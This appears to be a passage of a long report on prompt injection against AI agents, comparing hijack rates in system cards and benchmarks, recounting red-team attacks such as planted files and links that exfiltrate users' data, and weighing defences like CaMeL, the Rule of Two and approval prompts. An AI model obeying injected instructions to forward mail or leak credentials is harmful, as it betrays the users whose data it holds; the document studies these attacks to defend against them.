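| Opus 5, coding | Shade | 200 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | Shade | 200 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, computer use | Shade | 200 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |

The table's hijacking rates for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 (8.0%) and Opus 4.8 (31.5%) don't show which model was more robust, because they come from different attackers, environments and products. People usually find attacks that automated programs miss, and Anthropic picked the 129 environments so that the agent always sees the attack. The fall from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5 is better evidence of progress because both models took the same test.

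Auto mode made more difference here than the choice of model. Without auto mode, Mythos 5 was almost as easy to hijack as Opus 4.8, but no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded with auto mode on.

None of the 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 with auto mode on succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate would be 0.23%. They probably weren't, because the roughly 48 successes against the unprotected model all fell in 11 environments, where more than 40% of attempts worked. Zero successes across 129 environments gives a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the share of environments where attacks could succeed. Anthropic calls the test adaptive but doesn't specify whether the red-teamers could revise their attacks with auto mode on. If they couldn't, the result is weaker evidence that auto mode would stop an attacker who has studied it.

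### Coding and computer use

The other tests use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. In the coding tests, Shade had practised against earlier models on the same 40 scenarios before Anthropic used it on the new ones, so the rates for Opus 5 partly measure how well old attacks transfer. In the computer-use tests, Anthropic optimised Shade directly on the 14 test cases.

Only 0.56% of attack attempts against Opus 5 in coding scenarios succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Probes lowered these figures to 0.18% and 4 scenarios.

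Resistance to attacks in computer use has improved a great deal in a short time. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time with reasoning on. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 cases out of 14. Against Opus 5, attackers succeeded in one case out of 14 in every configuration.

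The coding results worsened for a while. According to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks over 200 attempts. The later Opus 4.8 gave way in 23 of 40 scenarios with reasoning on and in 38 with it off. Either Opus 4.8 was less resistant or Shade had become a much better attacker, or both. The attack success rate in one system card is a poor baseline for the next if the attacker has changed.

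### Comparing companies on a shared test

Anthropic and OpenAI both report results on a newer benchmark from Gray Swan. Anthropic adopted it after retiring the older Agent Red Teaming set, on which Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The new benchmark builds on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena but has 28 new scenarios, in which participants tried to cause irreversible harm such as data theft or unwanted payments. Anthropic's version uses 1,130 of the participants' attacks, chosen because they transferred well between models. The attack texts are fixed, so the benchmark measures resistance to skilled attacks that don't adapt to the model being tested.

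An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5 and a 5.5% chance against Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the chances were 0.2% and 0.5%. The most robust model from another company was Muse Spark, at 16.5% within 15 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol was at 20.0%. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards, so this difference in setup doesn't favour Claude.

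OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts for Astra with safeguards on. This isn't directly comparable with Opus 5's 2.0%, because OpenAI used a different set of attacks, 1,810 from two rounds of the competition. GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both cards, scored 27.0% on OpenAI's set, seven points worse than on Anthropic's. If the ratio of Astra's rate to Sol's were the same on both sets, Astra would score about 6% on Anthropic's. That is a guess based on one shared model, but it suggests that the gap between the two companies has narrowed.

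The benchmark isn't fully independent of the companies it ranks. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper behind it (Dziemian and colleagues), along with staff of the British and American government institutes. It would be hard for one company to bias the test in its favour with rivals and governments involved, but the companies all know in detail what kind of attack it contains.

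OpenAI also tests Astra with GPT-Red, the attacker it uses in training. The share of indirect injections resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. Resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. As with GPT-5.6, some of this resistance will come from the model's familiarity with GPT-Red. The indirect figure is an average over queries, so it doesn't show how many scenarios were broken.

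Another test resembles indirect injection, although OpenAI lists it under alignment. An agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that contained instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions in 52% of runs. Astra used the board in 27% of runs but never followed the instructions.

### An always-on agent that reads email

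The published test closest to the inbox example involved dots, agents that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. A dot runs on Astra and has its own cloud computer and browser. It works through email and connected apps without waiting for a request, so it constantly reads messages from strangers. OpenAI used an internal version of GPT-Red to write emails meant to make a dot forward mail, disclose private information or divert payments. The attacking model had information about the dot's task, its tools and its confirmation policy, which sets out when the dot must ask the user before acting.

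In the first of two tests, each run delivered 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks. None of the 16,600 attack emails in 100 runs succeeded. In the logs that OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged suspicious requests, held back the risky action and told the user or asked them about it. But attacks seldom make up a third of a real inbox, and an agent that has already spotted fifty may be more alert to the next. The second test avoided this problem by sending each attack to a fresh copy of the agent. GPT-Red started each chain with a single email and revised it after each failure. It made 2,638 valid attempts in 100 chains, about 26 per chain, and none succeeded.

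These are strong results against an informed, iterative attacker. But the attacker's true success rate could still be as high as about 3% per chain, and 26 attempts is few compared with the hundreds that researchers have allowed. OpenAI also doesn't report how often dots wrongly held back the harmless emails, so any loss of usefulness is unknown.

Human testers, who impersonated coworkers, online shops and other automated agents, did find problems in early tests with sensitive disclosures and with when dots asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy, which mitigated the problems in the scenarios it retested. Hidden instructions and malicious attachments generally failed, and no attempt to send data from a company address to a Gmail address succeeded. OpenAI acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain. It defends the launch by saying that the attacks typically needed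 a lot of preparation, plus either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several channels. It publishes no success rate for the human testers, which would have been useful to compare with GPT-Red's zeros.

### What the companies leave out

Anthropic publishes the most detail, but its browser results omit a setting that some customers use, which is probes without auto mode. Claude Cowork always runs with probes, even when auto mode is off. Anthropic left this setting out so that it could compare the bare model with the safest configuration. The success rate of attempts against Opus 5 with probes alone is presumably between 0% and 3.70%. For Opus 4.8 it might have been much higher than 0.08%, since probes alone cut successful attempts by about 70% in coding and 28% in computer use.

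Results from a public bug bounty, in which outsiders attack the live model, were also not yet available when Anthropic published the Opus 5 card. The card's section on prompt injection doesn't report how often auto mode blocks legitimate actions. Results on the new test set cover up to 15 attempts, down from 100 on the retired Gray Swan set.

Other companies have published less than Anthropic. VentureBeat compared the cards of spring 2026 and found prompt injection results for four kinds of agent task for Opus 4.8, one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and none for Google's Gemini 3 models. OpenAI tested known attacks on connected apps and reported one score. Meta had no card for a closed model at the time and relied on AgentDojo for its open software. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessors, but VentureBeat noted in February that Google had published no absolute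 success rates.

OpenAI's card for Astra has since closed part of the gap by including an outside benchmark, repeated attempts and the email tests. The card doesn't give a Gray Swan result for Astra without safeguards, so readers can't tell how much of the resistance comes from the model and how much from the filters. The *Agent Swarms* study gives rates for Gemini 4 Argon under a large attack budget, but its attacker and scenarios differ from those in either company's card.

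### Measurements from outside

Independent researchers have also tested these products, though often using older models or single attacks. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a third-party listing of benchmark results from May 2026, gives attack success rates of 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 27.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The ranking agrees with the developers' cards, but the listing includes few details of how the attacks were made. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, which covers attacks that arrive through a group chat, gives a rate of 100% for all five listed models. Fifteen cases are too few to establish an exact rate, but they are enough to show that a model with a good average can have hardly any protection in one channel. Salbego's *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (2026) describes an adaptive method,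 based on 14 models, for measuring such differences.

Attacks on finished products are more direct evidence because the product's own safeguards are in place. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, PromptArmor showed that a planted file could make it send a user's confidential files to an attacker. According to VentureBeat, the data left through Anthropic's own web address, which the product's network restrictions allowed. The attack worked with Claude Haiku and with Opus 4.5, the model that had scored 1.4% in the browser test a few months earlier.

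In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) reports a more recent claim by the independent researcher Johann Rehberger that an attack on Anthropic's coding agent succeeded 80% of the time with the auto mode safeguard on. This figure is for one attack on a coding agent, so it can't be compared directly with average rates for browsing agents. But the best attack can succeed more often than a developer's average over many attacks.

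### How 0% and 90% can both be right

In a study that is only a year old, Nasr and colleagues tested defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Their results differ in several ways from the zero attack success rates reported in the cards.

Their agents often ran on models that were easy to hijack, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Opus 5 without auto mode failed in only 11 of 129 browser environments. Their search could make 800 attempts per pair, compared with 10 in Anthropic's browser test and about 26 per chain in OpenAI's email test, and it had access to the detectors' confidence scores. The attacks also had different goals. An attack on StruQ succeeded if the model wrote a particular phrase, whereas Gray Swan's newer benchmark requires an irreversible harmful action, and instructions to take such an action are probably more suspicious.

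The unit used to count successful attacks may matter as much as any of these. Nasr and colleagues count scenarios broken at least once, and by that measure the Opus 5 card also contains a rate above 90%. It reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 with reasoning off succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 coding scenarios, or 95%, although only 17.44% of attempts succeeded.

One model can also have both low and high attack success rates at about the same time. Opus 4.5 let through 1.4% of attacks in Anthropic's protected browser, but 63% within 100 attempts on Gray Swan's older benchmark. That was the lowest rate among the models compared on the benchmark. The Decoder reports rates of up to 92% for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

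Better models and layered safeguards explain part of the improvement since 2025. Neither company has published a test in which an attacker makes 800 attempts while watching how auto mode responds, so it is unknown how much of the improvement would remain under such an attack.

### Has anyone solved it?

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on a test with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. The article adds that auto mode must be on, and contrasts the result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic called the problem far from solved when it published the 1.4% attack success rate in November 2025, and said that even 1% was a meaningful risk.

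OpenAI's position is about whether any defence can rule out every prompt injection, as a parameterised query rules out SQL injection, while the headline is about how often one product failed in one test. A product can have an excellent record without a guarantee that it will stop every injection.

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security expert Schneier (2026) considers prevention impossible in the general case but thinks developers are getting much better at blocking injections in specific cases. A reader commenting on the post disputed the claim of impossibility, arguing that the paper Schneier relied on concerns jailbreaks and that a model with a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The objection is fair in that nobody has proved that every possible model must be vulnerable. However, the agents people use today still read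 a single stream of tokens, and for them Schneier's description fits the evidence better than the claim that prompt injection is solved.

He has also described a "security trilemma", quoted in VentureBeat, in which a company can optimise an agent for speed, intelligence or security but not for all three. Auto mode doesn't disprove this, because it adds checks to every action and Anthropic's figures don't show how much time those checks take or how much of the user's work they block.

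### A million hostile pages

Suppose an agent falls for 0.1% of the injections it sees, and that its users' agents open hostile pages a million times in total. The expected number of hijackings is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000$$

The risk to any one user is small, because most people's agents will rarely open such a page. But the attacker doesn't care which users are affected. If each success yields an invoice with bank details, the attacker gets a thousand of them for the cost of putting up some web pages.

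If each page view were independent, a million views would nearly always produce between about 940 and 1,060 hijacks. Real attacks are less regular, because a text that works once on a model tends to work again. In the extreme case, one text in a thousand always works and the rest never do. Someone who publishes a random text will then probably get no hijacks, while someone who first tests a few thousand in private can expect to find one that works and publish only that, hijacking the agent on all million views. The 0.1% success rate is an average across texts, and a careful attacker would choose a text that works more often than that.

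A test the size of Anthropic's can't rule out such a rate. An agent that fails on 0.1% of attacks would get through 1,290 independent attempts without a failure about 27% of the time. The developer would need roughly 3,000 attempts without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, and that confidence would apply only to attacks like those in the test.

The safeguards are still worth having. At the rates for Opus 4.8, a million views would lead to 315,000 hijackings without auto mode and about 800 with it. The harm from those 800 would depend on what the agent can access and what it is allowed to send.

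## Limits that hold even when the agent is fooled

Suppose one of those 800 hijackings happens to the inbox assistant. The newsletter has passed the filters, the model has mistaken the planted paragraph for an instruction, and it now proposes to forward the invoice. It can do so only if it has a forwarding tool and that tool accepts the attacker's address. A developer can decide both in advance, without knowing how the attacker will word the planted paragraph.

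In their conference talk *From Prompts to Pwns*, Lynch and Harang (2025) of NVIDIA's red team advised developers to assume that attackers may control the model behind an agent and to choose the agent's tools accordingly. The Sophos contributor to SC Media compares this with a shift in ordinary computer security about ten years ago, when defenders stopped trying to block every piece of malware and began to limit how far an intruder could get.

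### What NVIDIA's red team kept finding

The team found four main weaknesses in six months of testing, according to a July 2026 post on NVIDIA's *AI Red Team* blog. The most common was a lack of access control. Several agents held an individual employee's credentials but answered anyone on the company network, so a colleague could use that employee's access and often copy the credentials for use elsewhere.

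The second weakness was code execution. Many agents have a tool that runs any command. Lists of permitted commands helped little, because a routine command to install a software package also runs whatever code the package contains. Even without such a tool, an agent could write to a settings file that another program would later execute.

Many agents could also connect to any outside server, which let the testers work directly on the machine behind the agent. Where the network blocked these connections, the testers had to do everything by talking to the agent, which was slower and less reliable. Finally, the agent could read files and settings that contained passwords and keys. Blocking the network protected these only partly, since the testers could still get the agent to display them in the chat.

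Keeping the mail server's key in a separate program solves most of that last problem. But if the agent writes the network request and the program only adds the key, a hijacked agent can send both to the attacker's server. The SC Media article therefore recommends tools that let the agent choose only an operation and its parameters, while the program sets the destination.

The most common protection NVIDIA's testers met was a system prompt against risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. They got past these by posing as administrators, moving towards the goal in small steps over a long conversation, or requesting a normal task with a harmful side effect. They conclude that controls have to sit outside the model. Their list of recommendations starts with access control, a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code) and a network that allows connections only to a short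 list of destinations, and it ends with using a recent model.

NVIDIA gives no counts. Its testers mostly chatted with the agents, so the findings are stronger evidence about direct attacks than about planted emails. A sandbox wouldn't stop the agent from forwarding the invoice, because the forwarding tool is meant to forward mail and the mail server has to be on the list of permitted destinations.

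### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together make theft possible. The agent can read private data, it takes in content an attacker may have written, and it can send data out. Access to the mailbox meets the first two conditions, since it holds the invoices and anyone can write to it, and the forwarding tool meets the third. If the developer removes any one of them, an attacker can't use the newsletter to steal the invoice, however persuasive its text is.

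Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes a design rule out of this. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input
- B: it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- C: it changes something or communicates with the outside

If a task needs all three properties, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise the agent. Property C is broader than the ability to send data out, which is Willison's condition. It also covers changes that send nothing to anyone, such as when an assistant marks a notice about a contract deadline as read in a mailbox.

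Meta gives its own example of an email assistant. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so it misses both the newsletter and a new customer's order. Without B, it has no access to real mail, so this setup makes sense only for testing. Without C, it reads everything but can send only to approved recipients or after the user has checked the draft.

The user loses nothing if C is dropped here, because a summary doesn't require sending anything. The program can withhold the forwarding tool for this request and offer it when the user asks to send something. It also has to strip outside images and unapproved links from the summary, because those can carry data out too. Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, it may browse the web without access to private data, then lose its outside connection before it opens private files. The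 attacker's text is still in its context at that point, but the agent can't send the private data out.

The rule doesn't prevent a misleading answer, as Meta acknowledges, and it can fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

### Closing the way out

Willison writes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that, of the three conditions for data theft, the agent's ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began to reach personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this with fixed limits on outgoing requests instead of a model's judgement. An injection in an uploaded file can still distort the answer. OpenAI's security chief describes the mode as a tool for people at elevated risk, and Willison infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined data thief.

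Fixed limits fail when the list of permitted destinations is wrong. Claude's chat assistant could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, plus links on pages it had already fetched. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for every letter of the alphabet, and the assistant spelled out its user's name, home city and employer by following one link after another. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included a public service that lets anyone log incoming requests. Salesforce had approved a domain whose registration had lapsed, so researchers registered it.

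Each of these was a specific gap that the company could close by correcting a rule, and Anthropic did so by no longer letting the assistant follow links from fetched pages. A classifier that misses 5% of attacks has no such rule to correct, which is why Willison considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security.

### CaMeL, step by step

Network limits don't help when the user wants something sent. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, handles such tasks by fixing the agent's actions before any model reads outside content. It builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" idea, in which a privileged model has tools but never sees outside content, and a quarantined model without tools reads that content instead.

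When the user asks for a summary of the unread mail, the privileged model writes a program along these lines, in a restricted form of Python:

```
mail = get_unread_mail()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these messages", mail)
show_to_user(summary)
```

The rest goes as follows:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary code and not a model, runs the first line. It stores the messages in a variable and attaches tags that record where they came from and who may read them.
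2. The second line passes the messages to the quarantined model. This model reads the planted paragraph and may well obey it, but all it can do is return text.
3. The interpreter stores that text as the summary, with tags inherited from the mail. The privileged model never sees it.
4. The third line shows the summary to the user.

The program contains no forwarding call, and the newsletter can't add one, so the invoice stays in the mailbox. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. If the program had several branches, the newsletter might influence which one ran, but it couldn't add a new branch.

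The tags matter when the plan includes sending something. If a user wants the latest invoice sent to an accountant whose address is in her last email, the quarantined model has to find that address, and an injection could make it return an attacker's address instead. Willison's original design would have sent the invoice there, a flaw he learned of from the CaMeL paper. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the remedy. The interpreter has a record that the address came from an email, so it applies a policy before sending. Mail to a known and trusted address goes out, and for any other address the program asks the user.

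*CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes the tags as two sets, the sources $S$ of a value and its permitted readers $R$. A policy is a short function that looks at the tool call and the tags and returns "allow" or "deny". When the program combines two values $x$ and $y$ into a third value $z$, the cautious rule is

$$S(z)=S(x)\cup S(y),\qquad R(z)=R(x)\cap R(y)$$

so $z$ counts as untrusted if either part does, and only people allowed to read both parts may read it. A summary that mixes the newsletter with the invoice's bank details therefore can't go to someone who may read only the newsletter.

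### What gets past it

CaMeL controls what the agent does much more than what it tells the user. The newsletter could still make the quarantined model report that a supplier has new bank details, or leave the contract notice out of the summary. If one call handles all forty messages, a single malicious message can falsify what the model reports about the other thirty-nine, whereas a separate call for each message limits the damage to the report on that message.

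The guarantee also depends on the privileged model receiving no hostile text, and this condition can fail when agents call other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and a third coordinated them. The user asked for a summary on Slack. The coordinator put the summary, which included an instruction planted in the database, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the request as a trusted instruction from its user, so its privileged model planned an extra email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

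The proposed fix passes instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent was protected separately, and 0.0% with the fix. The last two rates are so close that the case for the fix rests on the worked example. CaMeL's sending policies were switched off in these experiments, and a strict policy might have stopped that email.

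### CaMeL's results and its price

Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's claim that the design "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as stopping nearly all the attacks with comparable task performance. When Li, Cao and Xiao later tested CaMeL in *ToolFence* (2026), no attack on AgentDojo succeeded with any of four models, but with Qwen3-max the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 23.2%. An average run took 81.7 seconds instead of 6.3, because CaMeL calls a model repeatedly to write and correct its programs.

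Li, Cao and Xiao tested CaMeL as a rival to their own defence, so they had little reason to tune it well. However, CaMeL showed the same trade-off in the *AutoDojo* test.

ToolFence turns the user's request into permissions that specify which tool the agent may use, where each sensitive value must come from and how often the agent may act. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, the account number has to come from that file. Ordinary code checks each call, and an isolated model reviews steps the permissions don't cover. The table compares the two defences on Llama-3.3-70B.

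| Test | Where the attack is | CaMeL: ASR | CaMeL: ordinary tasks done | ToolFence: ASR | ToolFence: ordinary tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Tool results | 0.0% | 37.1% | 0.0% | 57.5% |
| Agent Security Bench | Tool results and stored memory | 12.1% | 39.4% | 5.1% | 60.1% |
| MCPTox | Tool descriptions | 14.4% | 38.1% | 7.2% | 59.4% |
| AgentLAB | Records spread over a long task | 40.2% | 34.3% | 38.3% | 54.2% |

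CaMeL's perfect score on AgentDojo evidently doesn't extend to every kind of attack. A plausible explanation for the MCPTox result is that the privileged model reads the tool descriptions before it plans, so an attacker who can alter them reaches the one model that should never see hostile text. In AgentLAB, the attacker plants false options in several records until the harmful step looks like part of the job. ToolFence did hardly better there, and its reviewing model sometimes granted overly broad permissions.

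Checking where values come from provided much of ToolFence's protection. When the researchers removed that check, the attacks' success rate on Agent Security Bench rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six designs that Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that today's models can support a general-purpose agent with reliable safety guarantees, so they ask what a narrower agent could do. All six designs require that untrusted input be unable to trigger a harmful action after a model has read it.

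| Pattern | Restriction | What the newsletter could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Nothing, but the assistant can't write a summary |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any mail | Change the contents, and perhaps the recipient, of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each message and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get itself put in the wrong category |
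| Dual LLM | The model that reads mail has no tools | Falsify the text which that model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before it reads any mail, as in CaMeL | Falsify values in the program, within the limits of any policies |
| Context minimisation | The program deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | As much as before, because the pattern targets direct injection |

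One of their examples is an agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. Under map-reduce, one copy of the model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file included in the email, but could do that anyway by sending a fake invoice.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little usefulness by planning its actions before it reads any mail, since strangers' mail should rarely determine which actions it takes. They based this on reasoning about designs rather than on measurements, and CaMeL's scores suggest the loss is larger. A planner that never receives results can't detect that its first search found the wrong document.

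Developers have been slow to adopt the more elaborate patterns. In spring 2026, the SC Media article found neither CaMeL nor the dual LLM pattern in any mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Simpler limits, such as Lockdown Mode and the sandbox in Claude Code, have spread further. The operating system enforces that sandbox, although users had to switch it on.

### When people approve by habit

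Several of these designs fall back on asking the user. That works best when the questions are rare and easy to answer, such as whether to send an invoice to an address the user has never written to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think reviewing an email at a desk is a small burden, but doing so through a voice assistant is much harder. Even an attentive user can't see stolen data that an injection has hidden in invisible characters.

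People become less careful when an agent asks for permission often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those commands may have been safe, so Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

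Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943.

Anthropic was making the case for its own classifier, and the testers worked in an environment where a bad command couldn't hurt them. People may take more care with their own files. The commands also required technical knowledge, unlike a question about an unknown email address. But the decline over a session is what you would expect if people stop reading.

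Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect taste more than safety concerns, but they suggest that people read a plan before they answer.

Willison accepts that constant approval doesn't work, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather run agents with no access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. For the inbox assistant, a policy that allows mail to known addresses and requires approval only for new ones would keep approval requests rare enough for people to read.

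### The cost in usefulness

The main objection to tight limits is that they remove the abilities that make an agent useful. The SC Media article says users want an agent to read their data, understand outside material and act on it, which is the same combination that makes it dangerous. It also says trial projects have failed because developers restricted the agent too much. Some ordinary tasks require an agent to follow a stranger's instructions. When a website emails a login code and explains where to enter it, an agent that ignores all such text can't log in. Meta concedes that its rule poorly suits agents that work in the background, with nobody present to approve their actions.

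Developers often grant far more access than a task needs, such as leaving the forwarding tool available while an agent writes a summary. Limits set for each request reduce usefulness less than limits set once for everything. Progent reduced usefulness only a little in the *AutoDojo* test, and ToolFence lowered the completion of ordinary tasks by only 1.0 to 4.3 percentage points across four benchmarks on the two main models. ToolFence can add permissions during a task. Under attack on Agent Security Bench, agents completed 44.3% of users' tasks with that feature and 35.8% without it. But somebody still has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper lists this among its limitations, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds such rules hard to think through.

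Better models may also lose less usefulness under these limits. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models and found that their version of CaMeL took less away from the more capable ones, with only a modest loss for the strongest. The more capable models also tend to resist more injections without help, so fewer attacks need the limits as their drawbacks shrink. A company whose agent pays suppliers still has good reason to accept a slower and stricter design, while someone who only wants newsletters summarised can get most of the protection by leaving out the forwarding tool.
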